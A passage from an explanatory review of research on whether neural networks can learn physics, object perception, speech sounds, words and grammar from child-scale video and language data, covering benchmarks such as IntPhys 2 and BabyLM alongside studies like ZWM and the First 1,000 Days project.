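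The videos come in groups of four. In one group, a silver ball rolls down a path. Two of the videos are physically possible: the ball bounces off a brick in one, and rolls straight on in the other, where there is no brick. The other two swap these endings, so the ball passes through the brick or changes course when there is no brick. A model that always assigns less surprise to straight paths scores 50%, because it gets the pair without a brick right and the pair with a brick wrong.

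| System | IntPhys (%) | IntPhys 2, main set (%) | IntPhys 2, held-out set (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.30 | 53.75 | 54.65 |
| V-JEPA 2, its successor | 87.22 | 57.51 | 56.40 |
| Cosmos, a video generator | 85.42 | 49.41 | 48.84 |
| VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels | 59.40 | 53.75 | 53.49 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that accepts video | 56.39 | 55.63 | 56.10 |
| People | not given | 96.44 | 92.44 |

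The scores on the main set overstate the models' performance because Bordes and colleagues ran most models about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best run. Meta keeps the answers to the 344 held-out videos private, so researchers can score a model on them only by submitting to Meta FAIR's leaderboard.

Limited memory is a more likely cause of the drop than visual clutter or camera movement. The videos last about ten seconds, and a network that sees three seconds at a time can't register the disappearance of an object it no longer has any record of. Clutter doesn't explain the drop, because V-JEPA scored only 52% and V-JEPA 2 only 54% on the easiest videos, which show colourful shapes in simple surroundings. Moving cameras don't seem to be the main problem either, since models were not consistently worse with them. But the results don't rule out the possibility that V-JEPA's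 predictions were reliable only for short, simple events like those in IntPhys.

Later scores are only a little higher, even though they come from an easier procedure that trains on labelled examples. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) trained readouts to classify IntPhys 2 videos from the internal activity of several networks, including video generators and V-JEPA 2. Every network scored between about 55% and 68%. These figures date from June 2026. The language models that Bordes and colleagues tested are now several generations old, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models would perform.

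Making realistic video is a different skill from noticing impossible events, but it shows similar gaps. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (2026) measured the output of eight video generators on 40 tasks, which ranged from mechanics to optics and melting. The best generator scored 57.76 out of 100 for physical consistency. (Here 50 is not the score for guessing.)

### Training on what children see

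V-JEPA learned from internet videos, which people film and edit so that others can follow them. A child's view might teach physics better, since children hold objects, drop them and walk around them. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) trained V-JEPA on SAYCam, 472 hours of video from cameras worn by three children aged 6 to 32 months. They tested it on IntPhys 2 alongside three other networks.

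| Network | Training video | Accuracy on IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | SAYCam, 472 hours | 0.50 |
| V-JEPA 2 | Internet and other video, over 1.7 million hours | 0.52 |
| VideoMAE | SAYCam | 0.53 |
| V-JEPA | How-to videos, 128 hours | 0.54 |

Su and colleagues conclude that changing the amount and type of video may not be enough, and that models may also need information about the child's own movements. They may be right, but the experiment is weak evidence for this because all four networks scored too close to chance to show whether any had learned more than the others. The network trained on 128 hours of how-to videos scored only 0.54, although that kind of training had produced over 70% on every principle in IntPhys. The network trained on the child's video might also have done well on IntPhys, which is an easier test.

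The recordings are also a small sample. Each child wore the camera for about two hours a week. If a young child is awake for ten hours a day, SAYCam recorded roughly 3% of what each child saw. Su and colleagues acknowledge both this and that the recordings lack information about movement.

Their plots of surprise over time also show nearly identical curves for possible and impossible videos, even for a pair that every model classified correctly, so a small random difference in the average can decide whether an answer counts as right. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) proposes a stricter test of whether a model's prediction error rises at the place and moment of the violation. A model whose surprise came from a flickering shadow in the corner would fail. Passing this test would still leave some doubt about what a model has learned. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*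 (2026) points out that benchmark scores alone don't fully separate a grasp of physical structure from a general ability to follow change over time.

### The structure of an infant's visual experience

Children see few things, which is one reason to doubt that they can learn much from what they see. In an early diary study, the psychologist Carolyn Mervis found that her one-year-old son's experience of ducks came mostly from three objects: a lifelike toy mallard, a soap dish and a Donald Duck sweet dispenser. Machine learning researchers usually want many varied examples of a category, so these three seem a poor basis for learning what a duck is.

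Ramirez, Clerkin and colleagues (2025) checked whether other children's experience is like this in *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets*. They counted how often each individual object, such as a particular cup or chair, appeared in head-camera recordings of 87 mealtimes from 14 infants aged 7 to 11 months. On average, the most common object in a category accounted for 48% of an infant's views of that category, and the three most common accounted for 78%.

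Repeated views of the same cup differ because the cup may be upright, upside down, half hidden or on the floor. The images therefore form linked clusters of very similar views, a structure the researchers call "lumpy". To test whether it helps, they trained three kinds of network to classify animal faces or everyday objects. Some training sets contained many views of a few individuals and a few views of the rest, while others of the same size contained the same number of views of each individual. For both faces and objects, all three kinds of network were slightly better at classifying individuals outside the training set when trained on the lumpy sets.

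The result counts against the assumption that repeated views of a few objects must be poor training data. The chicks that learned to recognise one object from new angles had seen even less variety. But the advantage was small and the networks learned from labels, so the result doesn't show how infants form categories.

Infants' eyesight also affects the visual input they learn from. Cai and colleagues found that networks did better after training on video that went from blurred and grey to sharp and coloured. To test whether the order mattered, they compared error scores on corrupted images, where lower is better. The grey-to-colour schedule scored 84.8, mixing the same stages at random scored 87.3, full colour throughout scored 90.8, and going from colour to grey scored 94.1. The mixed version included the same range of colours, so the benefit wasn't just from practising on greyer pictures.

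When the training video came from one of the SAYCam children, the staged schedule improved object recognition by 0.5 to 8.1 percentage points over standard training, depending on the network, and depth judgements by 2.8 to 8.1 points. The readouts for both tasks used labels.

Cai and colleagues go further and suggest that depth perception in infants is not innate. Part of their evidence is a simulation of the "visual cliff". Infants hesitate to cross this glass platform, which looks shallow on one side and deep on the other. A network trained on the staged schedule judged depth correctly in all three simulated scenes, but one trained on shuffled stages did not. With two possible answers per scene, guessing would get all three right one time in eight. Even a convincing result would show only that depth perception can be learned, and infants might still be born with it.

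### Predicting the next moment from a few patches

A child's view, then, has useful structure. V-JEPA may have failed to use it because of how the model learns or how the researchers tested it. Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) changed both the learning method and the testing method in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*.

Their network, the Zero-shot World Model (ZWM), learns from pairs of video frames between 150 and 450 milliseconds apart. Each frame is a grid of 1,024 small patches. The network sees all of the first frame, $f_1$, but only a random 10% of the patches in the second, $f_2$. It has to predict the pixels of the rest:

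$$\hat f_2 = \Psi(f_1, f_2^{\text{masked}}),$$

where $\Psi$ is the network and training reduces the squared difference between $\hat f_2$ and the real second frame.

The unequal masking is the important part of the design. The network can copy appearance from the first frame, so the few visible patches in the second frame mostly show where things have moved. If a patch of red cup appears slightly to the left of where it was, the network can infer that the rest of the cup has probably moved left too. After training, revealing 1% of the second frame reduced the error on permanently hidden patches by 65%, and revealing 10% reduced it by about 90%.

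After training, the researchers use the network to answer questions for which it has had no training or examples, which is what "zero-shot" means. Each answer comes from a short program with the same three steps:

$$x_\delta = \text{perturb}(x), \qquad \text{answer} = \text{aggregate}\big(\text{compare}(\Psi(x), \Psi(x_\delta))\big).$$

The program makes a small change to the input, compares the network's predictions with and without the change, and summarises the difference. The simplest version finds optical flow, meaning where each point in one frame has moved to in the next. It adds a small white dot at the point in the first frame and runs the network with and without the dot. The point has moved to the place where the two predicted second frames differ most. Shrivastava and colleagues used a red dot in much the same way to make video generators track objects.

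One program judges which of two points is farther away by using pictures from two side-by-side cameras, which stand in for two eyes. It measures how far each point shifts between the pictures, since nearer points shift more. The other programs build on this one.

### Finding an object by moving one patch

Finding an object's outline takes more steps. Suppose the input is a photograph of a mug and a spoon on a table, and the task is to find all the pixels that belong to the mug.

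1. The program uses the photograph as the first frame and hides almost all of the second. It leaves the corners visible and unchanged, which indicates that the camera isn't moving.
2. It takes a patch from the mug's handle and places it 30 pixels to the right in the second frame.
3. The network fills in the rest. In the videos it learned from, a handle that moves against a still background usually brings the rest of the mug with it, so the network draws the whole mug farther to the right.
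4. The program uses the white-dot method to measure how far each point has moved between the photograph and the imagined frame. The rim might have moved 29 pixels, the spoon 1 and the table 0.
5. It keeps the points that moved more than a threshold. It then repeats the process in eight directions, with shifts of between 25 and 35 pixels, and combines the results into one outline.

The network has learned from video which things tend to move together, and the program applies that knowledge to a still picture, so the mug never has to actually move.

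### What ZWM learned from children's video

Aw and colleagues trained ZWM on BabyView, which contains 868 hours of head-camera video from 34 children aged about five months to five years. They compared the resulting model, BabyZWM, with networks that had learned each task from labelled examples.

On real videos with human-marked points, the larger BabyZWM found the right position 65.0% of the time, averaged over several levels of precision. Three supervised systems scored between 58.0% and 62.5%. All the systems were limited to two frames, which suits ZWM but puts some of the others at a disadvantage. One of the supervised systems, the tracker CoTracker3, scored 58.0% with two frames and 74.5% with the whole video.

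At outlining objects, BabyZWM scored about 50 out of 100 for overlap with the correct answer, level with a supervised system at 50.6 and behind the best at 62.2. DINOv3, another network trained on the same children's video, scored 48.4, or 51.9 with sharper images than BabyZWM received. Aw and colleagues obtained its outlines by grouping image patches with similar internal descriptions. Other methods can therefore also learn to separate objects using video from a child's view, though the researchers had to pick DINOv3's best layer and threshold.

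The physics test used 100 pairs of photographs of a hand moving things on a table. The network received the first photograph, along with the hand's position in the second as marked by a person. It had to predict what happened to the objects, such as whether a pushed object knocked into another or an object fell when the hand removed its support. The larger BabyZWM was right in 95% of trials when the researchers measured error in pixels, and in 99% when they used a measure closer to human judgements of similarity.

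V-JEPA 2 scored 96% on this test after its usual training but only 37% after training on BabyView. Its scores and ZWM's are not strictly comparable, because the researchers compared V-JEPA 2's internal descriptions instead of pixels. But the drop in V-JEPA 2's score suggests that the learning method matters a great deal when the data come from children.

The test is also lenient, since it counts a prediction as right if it is closer to the real outcome than to the original scene. A blurred or partly wrong prediction can therefore pass. The larger BabyZWM scored 0.84 out of 1 on a finer measure of how closely the moved object matched the real outcome. The network did worst when one object was supporting another.

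In the stricter test of learning from little variety, Aw and colleagues trained the network on 132 hours of video from one child, recorded between the ages of 9 and 30 months. It performed about as well as BabyZWM on most tasks. They also trained versions on the same recordings in order of age, in a single pass, mixing clips only within windows of five minutes, half an hour or a day. Neural networks often forget old material when they learn new material in sequence, but these versions also performed about as well.

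Even so, the training video resembles young infants' experience less than the number of hours suggests. A full training run processes about 950 hours of video, or roughly 95 days of waking experience. But the cameras recorded what children saw from five months of age, or from nine months in the single-child run. By then, infants have passed many of the tests that started this debate. Older children also sit up, crawl and handle objects, so their video may contain evidence about physics that a three-month-old doesn't get.

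### How much came from the mask and how much from the readout

Aw and colleagues changed one part of their design at a time to test how much each contributed. They trained the same network on the same video with different masks, then read out its answers either with their own programs or by matching patches with similar internal descriptions.

| Visible during training | Readout | Flow (%) | Depth (%) | Outlines (out of 100) |
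|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of frame 1, 10% of frame 2 | Perturb and compare | 61.6 | 94.2 | 49.6 |
| All of frame 1, 10% of frame 2 | Match patches | 52.6 | 87.2 | 41.7 |
| 10% of both | Perturb and compare | 54.2 | 71.8 | 47.9 |
| 10% of both | Match patches | 34.4 | 69.5 | 37.9 |
| 55% of both | Perturb and compare | 48.2 | 73.8 | 21.3 |
| 55% of both | Match patches | 12.7 | 54.3 | 16.3 |

The unequal mask and the readout both helped on every task, but their relative importance varied. For depth, replacing the unequal mask with one that left 10% of both frames visible lowered the score by 22.4 percentage points, while replacing the readout lowered it by 7. For outlines, replacing the mask in the same way lowered the score by only 1.7 points, while replacing the readout lowered it by 7.9. Finding an object's outline thus depends quite heavily on the readout, a procedure that the researchers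 wrote.

### The order in which the skills appeared

Aw and colleagues saved the network at several points in training, so they could see when each skill appeared. For each skill, they measured how much of the training it took to reach half, and then 80%, of the total improvement.

| Skill | Training needed for half of the improvement | Training needed for 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Relative depth | 3.3% | 4.6% |
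| Intuitive physics | 5.4% | 8.7% |
| Optical flow | 3.6% | 17.4% |
| Object outlines | 12.6% | At least 69.8% |

The researchers didn't set this order in advance, but it depends partly on how they measured it, since flow comes before physics at the halfway point and after it at 80%. The figure for outlines is a minimum because that skill was still improving when training ended.

Depth appears before flow, even though the depth program works by measuring flow, probably because the depth test only requires judging which of two points is farther away. A rough measurement is enough for that, whereas scores on the flow test depend on precision down to a single pixel. Aw and colleagues warn that differences in difficulty, scoring and maximum scores affect the order, so it does not simply show the sequence in which the underlying abilities develop. They offer the order as a prediction about children,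 and checking it would require giving children and networks matching tests.

### What was built in and what was not tested

Aw and colleagues call their position a form of "architectural nativism". In their view, the architecture, the learning rule and the readout programs could be innate, while experience supplies the content. They take their results as evidence against strong claims that concepts are innate.

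The line between program and content is not so clear. The outline program treats whatever moves together as one object. This rule is close to Spelke's principle that objects are connected bodies, and the network didn't learn it, because the programmers put it in the readout. The depth program similarly assumes that nearer things shift more between the two eyes' views. A nativist could fairly call these assumptions small pieces of core knowledge.

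These pieces are very small, though. The network still had to learn how mugs, hands and spoons move, and no program could find a mug's outline without that knowledge. ZWM first learned how patches move, and a few lines of code then divided the scene into objects, which reverses the order Spelke thought necessary. This makes it plausible that an infant could start with much less than a concept of an object. We don't know where an infant would get the equivalent of those few lines. Aw and colleagues suggest that evolution may have wired them in, or that a child might learn them or construct them when needed, but they haven't tested any of these possibilities.

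The researchers also chose not to test object permanence, arguing that tests with hidden objects mainly measure working memory and that a failure would be hard to interpret. ZWM sees only two frames, so it can't remember an object that has gone out of sight. That is a sensible reason to leave hidden objects out of a physics test, but the omission means that ZWM's success doesn't address the best evidence for innate knowledge, which comes from infants and chicks that expect hidden objects to still be there.

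V-JEPA learned such an expectation for simple scenes, but from internet video that it replayed many times. Training a version of ZWM with a longer memory on one child's recordings, then testing it with hidden objects, would test much more directly whether a child could learn object permanence by watching. Aw and colleagues call longer memory an important next step. They also expect predicting further ahead to be difficult, because the present network gives a single blurred average when several outcomes are possible.

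## Learning words and grammar from what a child hears

Large language models show that a general network can learn to use language, but they read far more text than any child hears. The poverty-of-the-stimulus argument is about the limited speech children hear, so a fair test must limit a network's input similarly. Researchers have run such tests on three parts of the problem: connecting words with things, finding sounds and words in continuous speech, and telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

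### How much language a child hears

Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, estimated how many words people hear or read and compared the totals with the training data of language models:

| Learner | Words or tokens |
|---|---|
| Five-year-old who hears little speech | 6 million |
| Five-year-old who hears a lot | 60 million |
| Twenty-year-old who reads a lot | 400 million |
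| GPT-3 (2020) | 500 billion |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 1 trillion |
| A company's model, according to a 2023 leak | 3.6 trillion |

Words and tokens aren't quite the same unit, but the gap between models and people is far too large for that to matter. GPT-3 had about 1,250 times as much language to learn from as the well-read adult. The model in the leak had about 600,000 times as much as the five-year-old who hears little speech. The gap has since grown, as Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024.

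Frank offers three explanations for why children need so much less. They may start with core knowledge or with brain structures that help them acquire it quickly. They also see, touch and smell the things that people talk about. And much of the speech they hear is part of a conversation with them, often in simplified language. Only the first explanation favours nativism, and it covers innate brain structures as well as innate knowledge. The psychologist Caroline Rowland and colleagues also stress that children learn actively and socially, in a framework described in the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Brains over Bots*.

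Part of the gap between the number of words a model is trained on and the number a child hears exists because they learn different things. A large model learns law, chemistry, programming and dozens of languages from trillions of words, while a five-year-old learns no law, chemistry or programming. The model's total therefore overstates how much text a network needs to learn the grammar of one language.

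In August 2026, several news stories said that babies are still much better than AI at learning language. *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) traces them to a feature published the day before in *MIT Technology Review*, which was based on interviews and not on a new experiment. Frank, one of the experts interviewed, said that toddlers produce recognisable sentences after hearing 10 to 30 million words, while training GPT-2, an early language model, on 30 million words yields a "nonsense generator". This is essentially the comparison from 2023. "Nonsense generator" fairly describes what the standard training method produces, but other methods might do better with the same words.

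### Connecting words with objects

Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, asked whether a network could learn what words refer to from one child's experience. They used 61 hours of SAYCam head-camera recordings, made when the child was 6 to 25 months old. The recordings cover roughly 1% of the child's waking hours in that period.

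The network received video frames and transcripts of what people were saying at the time. Training was contrastive, as in the newborn-chick study, but it paired each frame with the accompanying words instead of with another image. A single frame isn't enough to learn what "ball" means, since it may also contain a rug, a dog and a parent. But balls are more common in frames paired with "ball" than in other frames, and over many examples the network can learn to associate the word with the object.

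To test the network, the researchers gave it a word and four pictures, and it had to pick the picture that matched. On pictures from the child's recordings, it chose correctly 61.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. On pictures of unfamiliar objects against a plain background, it scored 34.7%, so some of what it had learned carried over to new examples, but not much.

According to one theory of word learning, children need only general mechanisms for noticing what occurs together, while according to others they need more specialised constraints on what a word can mean. The experiment supports the first theory for some common nouns. However, the network had an easier task than a child does, because it was given transcripts in which speech was already divided into written words. Scientific American's report on the study pointed out that children also learn verbs, sentence structure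 and abstract concepts from their own experience, and the experiment didn't test whether a network could do that.

### Recording the first thousand days

Speech is a nearly continuous stream of sound, without spaces between words, and the same word sounds different each time. Before infants can connect "ball" with balls, they have to discover which differences in sound matter in their language and which sequences of sound recur.

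A group at Princeton led by the neuroscientist Uri Hasson set out to record enough of children's lives to study this. For *The First 1,000 Days (1kD) Project* (Raviv, Hasenfratz and colleagues, 2026), they installed cameras and microphones in the homes of 15 American families with 17 infants. The devices ran for 12 to 14 hours a day over a median of 944 days and produced about 1.18 million hours of recordings, counting each device separately. Families could delete anything they wanted, and the children will be able to delete the recordings once they turn 18.

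Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues (2026), in *The Richness of Experience*, then trained a separate model for each of eight of these children. Software found and transcribed the minutes when someone was speaking near the child, which gave between 6 and 27 million words per child. The detailed figures come from the March 2026 preprint. *Science* published the study in November, and Anastasia Kuznetsova-Fantoni's (2026) coverage in the Russian science magazine *N + 1* describes the same design and main findings.

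### From sound to words

The model has two main parts, both with random starting weights. The first, the encoder, divides speech into 20-millisecond slices and gives each slice one of 512 labels. Nobody decides what the labels stand for. During training, the software hides 80% of the input from one copy of the encoder, which must predict the labels that another copy assigns to the complete recording. V-JEPA learned to fill in missing video in a similar way.

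The second part, the decoder, merges neighbouring slices with the same label into one unit and learns to predict the next unit from those before it. Language models learn the same task with text instead of sound. Someone who hears "bana" can easily predict the rest of "banana", but many different sounds could follow the end of the word. A familiar word should therefore show up as a stretch of sound that the decoder predicts well from beginning to end.

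Most networks go through their whole training set many times in random order. Raviv and colleagues instead gave each model one day of speech at a time, in the order the child heard it. The daily amount rose from two hours in the early months to eight hours at 14 months. At the end of each day, the software replayed speech from earlier days, with recent days the most likely to be replayed. The researchers modelled this replay on evidence that sleeping brains replay recent experiences.

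### What the models learned

Every week, the researchers tested each model on the following week's speech, which it hadn't yet trained on. They first compared the encoder's labels with the 39 phonemes of English, the sounds that distinguish one word from another. They counted a phoneme as learned when at least 30% of its occurrences received labels that the encoder used mostly for that phoneme.

By this standard, the model of a child they call Coral learned 38 of the 39 phonemes. The exception was the "zh" sound in "measure", which was too rare in the recordings. Most of the improvement came in the first eight months, and by about 15 months the model had learned all 38. The other children's models learned between 36 and 38. Since the count rose steeply with training, the untrained network's structure can't explain most of it. But a model could miss two-thirds of a phoneme's occurrences and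 still meet the standard.

For words, the researchers used a standard vocabulary list that parents fill in to report which words their child understands. After they removed phrases and a few other items, it had 649 words. Coral's model learned nearly all of them by 24 months, but only when it received all the speech:

| Share of Coral's daily speech | Listed words learned by 24 months |
|---|---|
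| 10% | 0 |
| 30% | 80 of 649 |
| 70% | About 90% as many as with all the speech |
| 100% | Nearly all |

Raviv and colleagues take this as a reason to record children more densely. It also suggests that the model learns much less efficiently than a child. At eight hours a day and a typical 3,500 words an hour, the full record contains about 840,000 words a month. A tenth of that is 84,000, close to Frank's estimate of 100,000 a month for children who hear little speech. Those children still learn to talk, but the model trained on a tenth of the record learned none of the listed words. The model may have failed partly because, unless researchers compensate, a model that receives a tenth of the speech also adjusts its weights a tenth as often.

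Replay also made a large difference. The model struggled to learn words when it heard each day's speech five times or fewer, and needed about 25 to 30 exposures. To reach 25, a child who hears eight hours of speech a day would have to replay all of it 24 times every night, or 192 hours of speech. This isn't impossible, because replay in animals' brains can run many times faster than the original experience, but nobody has shown that infants replay anything close to all the speech they hear.

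### How much of the match was fitted

The researchers compared the ages at which each child and its model reached nine milestones, from 10% to 90% of the vocabulary list. The average difference across the eight children was 22 days, with a range of 15 to 56. The children differed far more from one another, reaching half the list at ages from about 12 to 22 months.

This would be an impressive prediction if the models had received only the speech. But the researchers also set three parameters for each child separately, using the same parents' reports that they later compared with the models. One was how often the model adjusts its weights:

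$$\text{updates per hour} \approx \frac{100{,}000}{H \times X}$$

Here $H$ is the number of hours of speech the child had heard, counting from two months of age, by the time it understood 50 words, and $X$ is the number of exposures. Suppose $X$ is 25. A child who understood 50 words after 1,000 hours would get a model that updates four times an hour, and a child who took 2,000 hours would get one that updates twice an hour. Both models would have made 100,000 updates when their child reached 50 words, so the model automatically learns more slowly if the child does.

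For the second parameter, the amount of replay, the researchers chose whichever of four options best matched the child. They set the third, the point at which the decoder starts learning at full speed, to the age when the child understood about half of the list, which is also one of the milestones in the comparison.

The small timing error therefore shows mainly that one architecture can be tuned to fit eight children. Results were mixed for some features of the curves that were less directly fitted. The models captured only part of the differences in how steeply children's vocabularies grew, but the order in which nouns appeared matched the children's well, at least for the children with longer recordings. A clearer test would be to train a model on one child's speech with another child's settings. Experience would explain the differences between children if the model's timing followed the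 speech, and the fitting would explain them if the timing followed the settings.

The comparison also relies on extrapolation. When children reached 16 months, their parents stopped reporting which words they understood, so the children's figures after that age come from extending a fitted curve. For three of the children, the researchers had too little speech, so they extended the model's curve as well.

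### What "learned" means for a model that only hears

The parents reported which words their children understood, but the models received only sound, so Coral's model could learn "spoon" without any information about spoons. A word counted as learned once the decoder had predicted it successfully at least 15 times. A prediction was successful if at least 90% of the word passed without a sharp drop in the decoder's confidence, even if the probability was as low as 5%. The researchers found similar learning curves with other settings. The test used transcripts to mark where each word began, so it didn't show that the model could find the start of a word by itself.

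Children's knowledge of a word doesn't have a clear starting point either. *Continuous developmental changes in word recognition and language learning across early childhood* (Frank, Marchman and colleagues, 2026) combined data from many experiments and found that children get steadily better at recognising words from infancy to age five. Any cut-off for when a child or a model has "learned" a word is therefore partly a choice, which makes a close match between two such cut-offs less meaningful.

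The models learned from synthetic speech instead of the original recordings, which were full of echoes, background noise and people talking at once. A speech synthesiser read the transcripts aloud in eight clear female voices, one of which resembled the mother's. The software then kept a segment only if a speech recogniser could transcribe it almost perfectly, so the models never had to separate speech from noise or handle the way people really talk to babies. Both the synthesiser and the recogniser had already learned English from large amounts of data.

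Finally, the designers supplied a schedule by holding back the decoder's learning until the encoder's labels were stable, so that the model learned sounds before words. As with Elman's growing memory, this builds in timing but no knowledge of English. Raviv and colleagues didn't build in any phonemes or words, but their general learner found units that correspond to nearly all the phonemes when given clear speech, lots of replay and a helpful schedule. This is good evidence against the claim that a learner needs an innate list of speech sounds. It is much weaker evidence about how children learn words, because understanding a word requires more than predicting its sound.

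### Learning grammar from 100 million words

The BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition that started in 2023, is the main test of whether networks can learn grammar from a human amount of language. It limits training to 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category. Only 29 million words of the standard 100-million-word collection are speech to children, and 41 million are children's books and simplified Wikipedia articles, which infants can't read. Most of the rest is film subtitles and adult conversation. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) notes that the challenge's engineering and scientific goals can conflict, since a trick that raises scores may have no counterpart in children.

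The most important grammar test, BLiMP, uses pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as "The toys on the shelf are old" and "The toys on the shelf is old". The model passes if

$$P(\text{grammatical sentence}) > P(\text{ungrammatical sentence}),$$

so it needs no training in judging grammar and guessing scores 50%. GPT-BERT, the winner in 2024, got about 86% right after training on 100 million words and about 81% after training on 10 million. Individual people agree with the expected answers about 89% of the time. A model can therefore learn most of the grammar in this test from a human amount of text, which greatly narrows the gap that Frank described. But choosing the better of two sentences is easier than holding a conversation, so this doesn't contradict Frank's remark about GPT-2.

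The results were much worse on a test of basic knowledge about the world, including physical and social situations. After training on 100 million words, GPT-BERT scored about 58%, compared with 50% for guessing, as before. Children know a great deal about such situations before they can say much. But they have sources of information besides text, so a low score for a network that only reads doesn't show that children are born with this knowledge.

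In 2025, the organisers also limited models to ten passes through a full-sized collection. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, explain that memories of past experience might help children learn, but that dozens or hundreds of repetitions are implausible. The First 1,000 Days models needed 25 to 30 exposures to each day's speech, which would have broken this rule.

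Changes to the architecture or the training objective worked better that year than the most popular strategy, a curriculum that gives a model simpler material first. According to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026), the best system for language tasks in the 10-million-word category learned by filling in hidden words, and adjusted which words to hide as training went on. The designers improved the general learning method without adding any grammatical rules, so these successes don't support innate grammar. They do confirm that a learner's starting design has a large effect on how much it learns from the same words.

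Two of Frank's explanations for children's efficiency received little support. If seeing things makes language easier to learn, adding pictures should have helped, but no entry beat the organisers' own image-and-text models in 2024, and such models were still hard to train in 2025. Letting a model interact with a larger "teacher" model produced some good systems, but scores were generally higher in the ordinary text-only category. Captioned photographs and corrections from a chatbot are poor substitutes for a child's experience, so these results are better evidence about current methods than about whether vision and conversation help children.

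The organisers also hoped to test models by giving them a few examples of a task in the prompt, but found that models trained on so little text couldn't learn reliably from such examples. They cite evidence that the internal components needed for this appear only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. Frank had pointed out the same contrast with children, who can learn a new board game from an explanation. The gap between children and networks remains large here, though it has become fairly small for grammatical judgement.

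Most of this research concerns English. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) announced a multilingual category, which covers English, Dutch and Chinese (*Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, 2026). *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) reports results from 18 teams, the best of which scored 60.99 for language understanding. One successful approach used the structure of Chinese writing, which isn't available to a child who can't yet read.

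Spelling helps in English as well, because text is already divided into words, and usually into a fixed set of word parts. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) describes models that learn how to divide words during training, so this step no longer has to be designed in, although the models still start from letters rather than sound. Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *Bigger is not always better*, argue that models trained on human amounts of data are also more useful for studying how people process language, because researchers can train many of them and change one thing at a time.

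### Removing a construction from the text

A high BLiMP score doesn't show how a model learned the grammar. The model may have seen many sentences like those in the test, while Chomsky's argument is about sentences that children judge correctly without having heard anything like them. Researchers can recreate the child's situation by deleting every example of a construction from the training text and testing whether the model learns it anyway.

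*Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* (Kanishka Misra and Kyle Mahowald, 2024) examines phrases such as "a beautiful five days", which are odd because "a" normally goes with a singular noun. English speakers accept this phrase but not "beautiful a five days" or "a five beautiful days". Misra and Mahowald removed all such phrases from the 100-million-word BabyLM collection and trained models from scratch on the rest. These models still scored the correct version higher than the scrambled ones more often than chance, though less often than models trained on the full text.

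The models did worse when the researchers also removed related phrases such as "a few days", in which "a" also goes with a plural noun. This suggests that the models had built a rare pattern from more common ones. This is a direct counterexample to the idea that knowledge of a construction must be innate if the learner has never encountered it.

In *Filtered Corpus Training* (2024), Abhinav Patil, Jaap Jumelet and colleagues applied the same method to a wide range of grammatical patterns, using both transformers and an older type of recurrent network. The transformers were better at predicting text, but both types did surprisingly well, and about equally well, at judging sentences containing patterns the researchers had removed from the training text. So the ability doesn't depend on one particular architecture.

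Another experiment favoured the nativists. To turn "The boy who is talking can read" into a question, English speakers move the main verb's auxiliary to the front, giving "Can the boy who is talking read?" A simpler rule, moving the first auxiliary, would produce "Is the boy who talking can read?" The two rules give the same result for short sentences such as "The boy can read", and Chomsky argued that children choose the right one with little evidence. Aditya Yedetore and colleagues (2023), in *How poor is the stimulus?*, trained networks on transcripts of speech to children. The networks predicted the text well, but the questions they formed fitted the simpler, wrong rule better than the right one.

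That result is important because the training text was much closer to what children hear than the BabyLM collection is. It shows that these networks lacked a bias that children have, but not that the bias is specific to language. Shikhar Murty and colleagues (2023) found that transformers trained on an artificial version of the task, with no grammar added, eventually used the correct rule if training continued long after they had mastered the familiar sentences. But children don't get nearly that much practice on a tiny artificial language, so it remains an open question whether learners with realistic input could do the same.

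Networks also learn words in a different order from children. In *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2022), Tyler Chang and Benjamin Bergen tracked over 600 words from the vocabulary list that parents use. When the models learned a word depended much more on how common it was than it does for children. Children learn words for concrete things relatively early, even though words such as "of" are far more common. We would expect this if children learn from seeing and handling things as well as from hearing people talk.

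### Language development in the brain

There is more agreement when researchers compare networks with the brain. In *Emergence of Language in the Developing Brain*, Linnea Evanson and colleagues (2025) studied 46 children, teenagers and adults who had electrodes in their brains to monitor epilepsy. The youngest were two to five years old. All the participants listened to an audiobook of *The Little Prince* while the electrodes, more than 7,400 in total, recorded their brain activity.

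The researchers tested whether features of the speech, or the internal activity of a language model processing the same story, could predict the signal at each electrode. In the youngest children, a region involved in hearing already responded to the rapidly changing features that distinguish speech sounds. Other regions responded to whole words, which change more slowly, only in older participants. Language models progressed similarly. As training continued, they developed representations that matched activity in adult brains but not in young children's.

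This makes it more plausible that learning from language can produce the kind of organisation found in an adult brain. But the models were trained on far more language than the participants had heard, and the similarity may reflect only that sounds are simpler than words and so come first for almost any learner. Even the youngest participants could already understand speech, so the experiment missed the first steps of learning language. Older people also have both more experience and more mature brains, and the recordings can't separate the effects of the two. Comparing children of the same age who have heard very different amounts of language would better show how much of the change depends on experience.

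## Learning by acting in rich environments

A network trained on a child's video or speech learns from a recording of someone else's choices. It receives only what the camera or microphone picked up as the child turned her head, dropped the spoon or asked for the ball. Su and colleagues suspected that the missing information about movement was one reason their networks learned so little physics. Some researchers make the stronger claim that a rich world, and the freedom to act in it, can produce general skills that nobody teaches one by one.

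### What a learner gains by acting

A learner that can act can choose its own data. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, point out that a system that only observes has no built-in way to decide which data it needs next. The paper cites evidence that infants start choosing early, paying most attention to sequences of intermediate complexity.

Acting also helps to separate cause from correlation. Suppose a toy plays music and flashes whenever a parent presses its button. A baby who only watches finds that

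$$P(\text{flash} \mid \text{music}) = 1,$$

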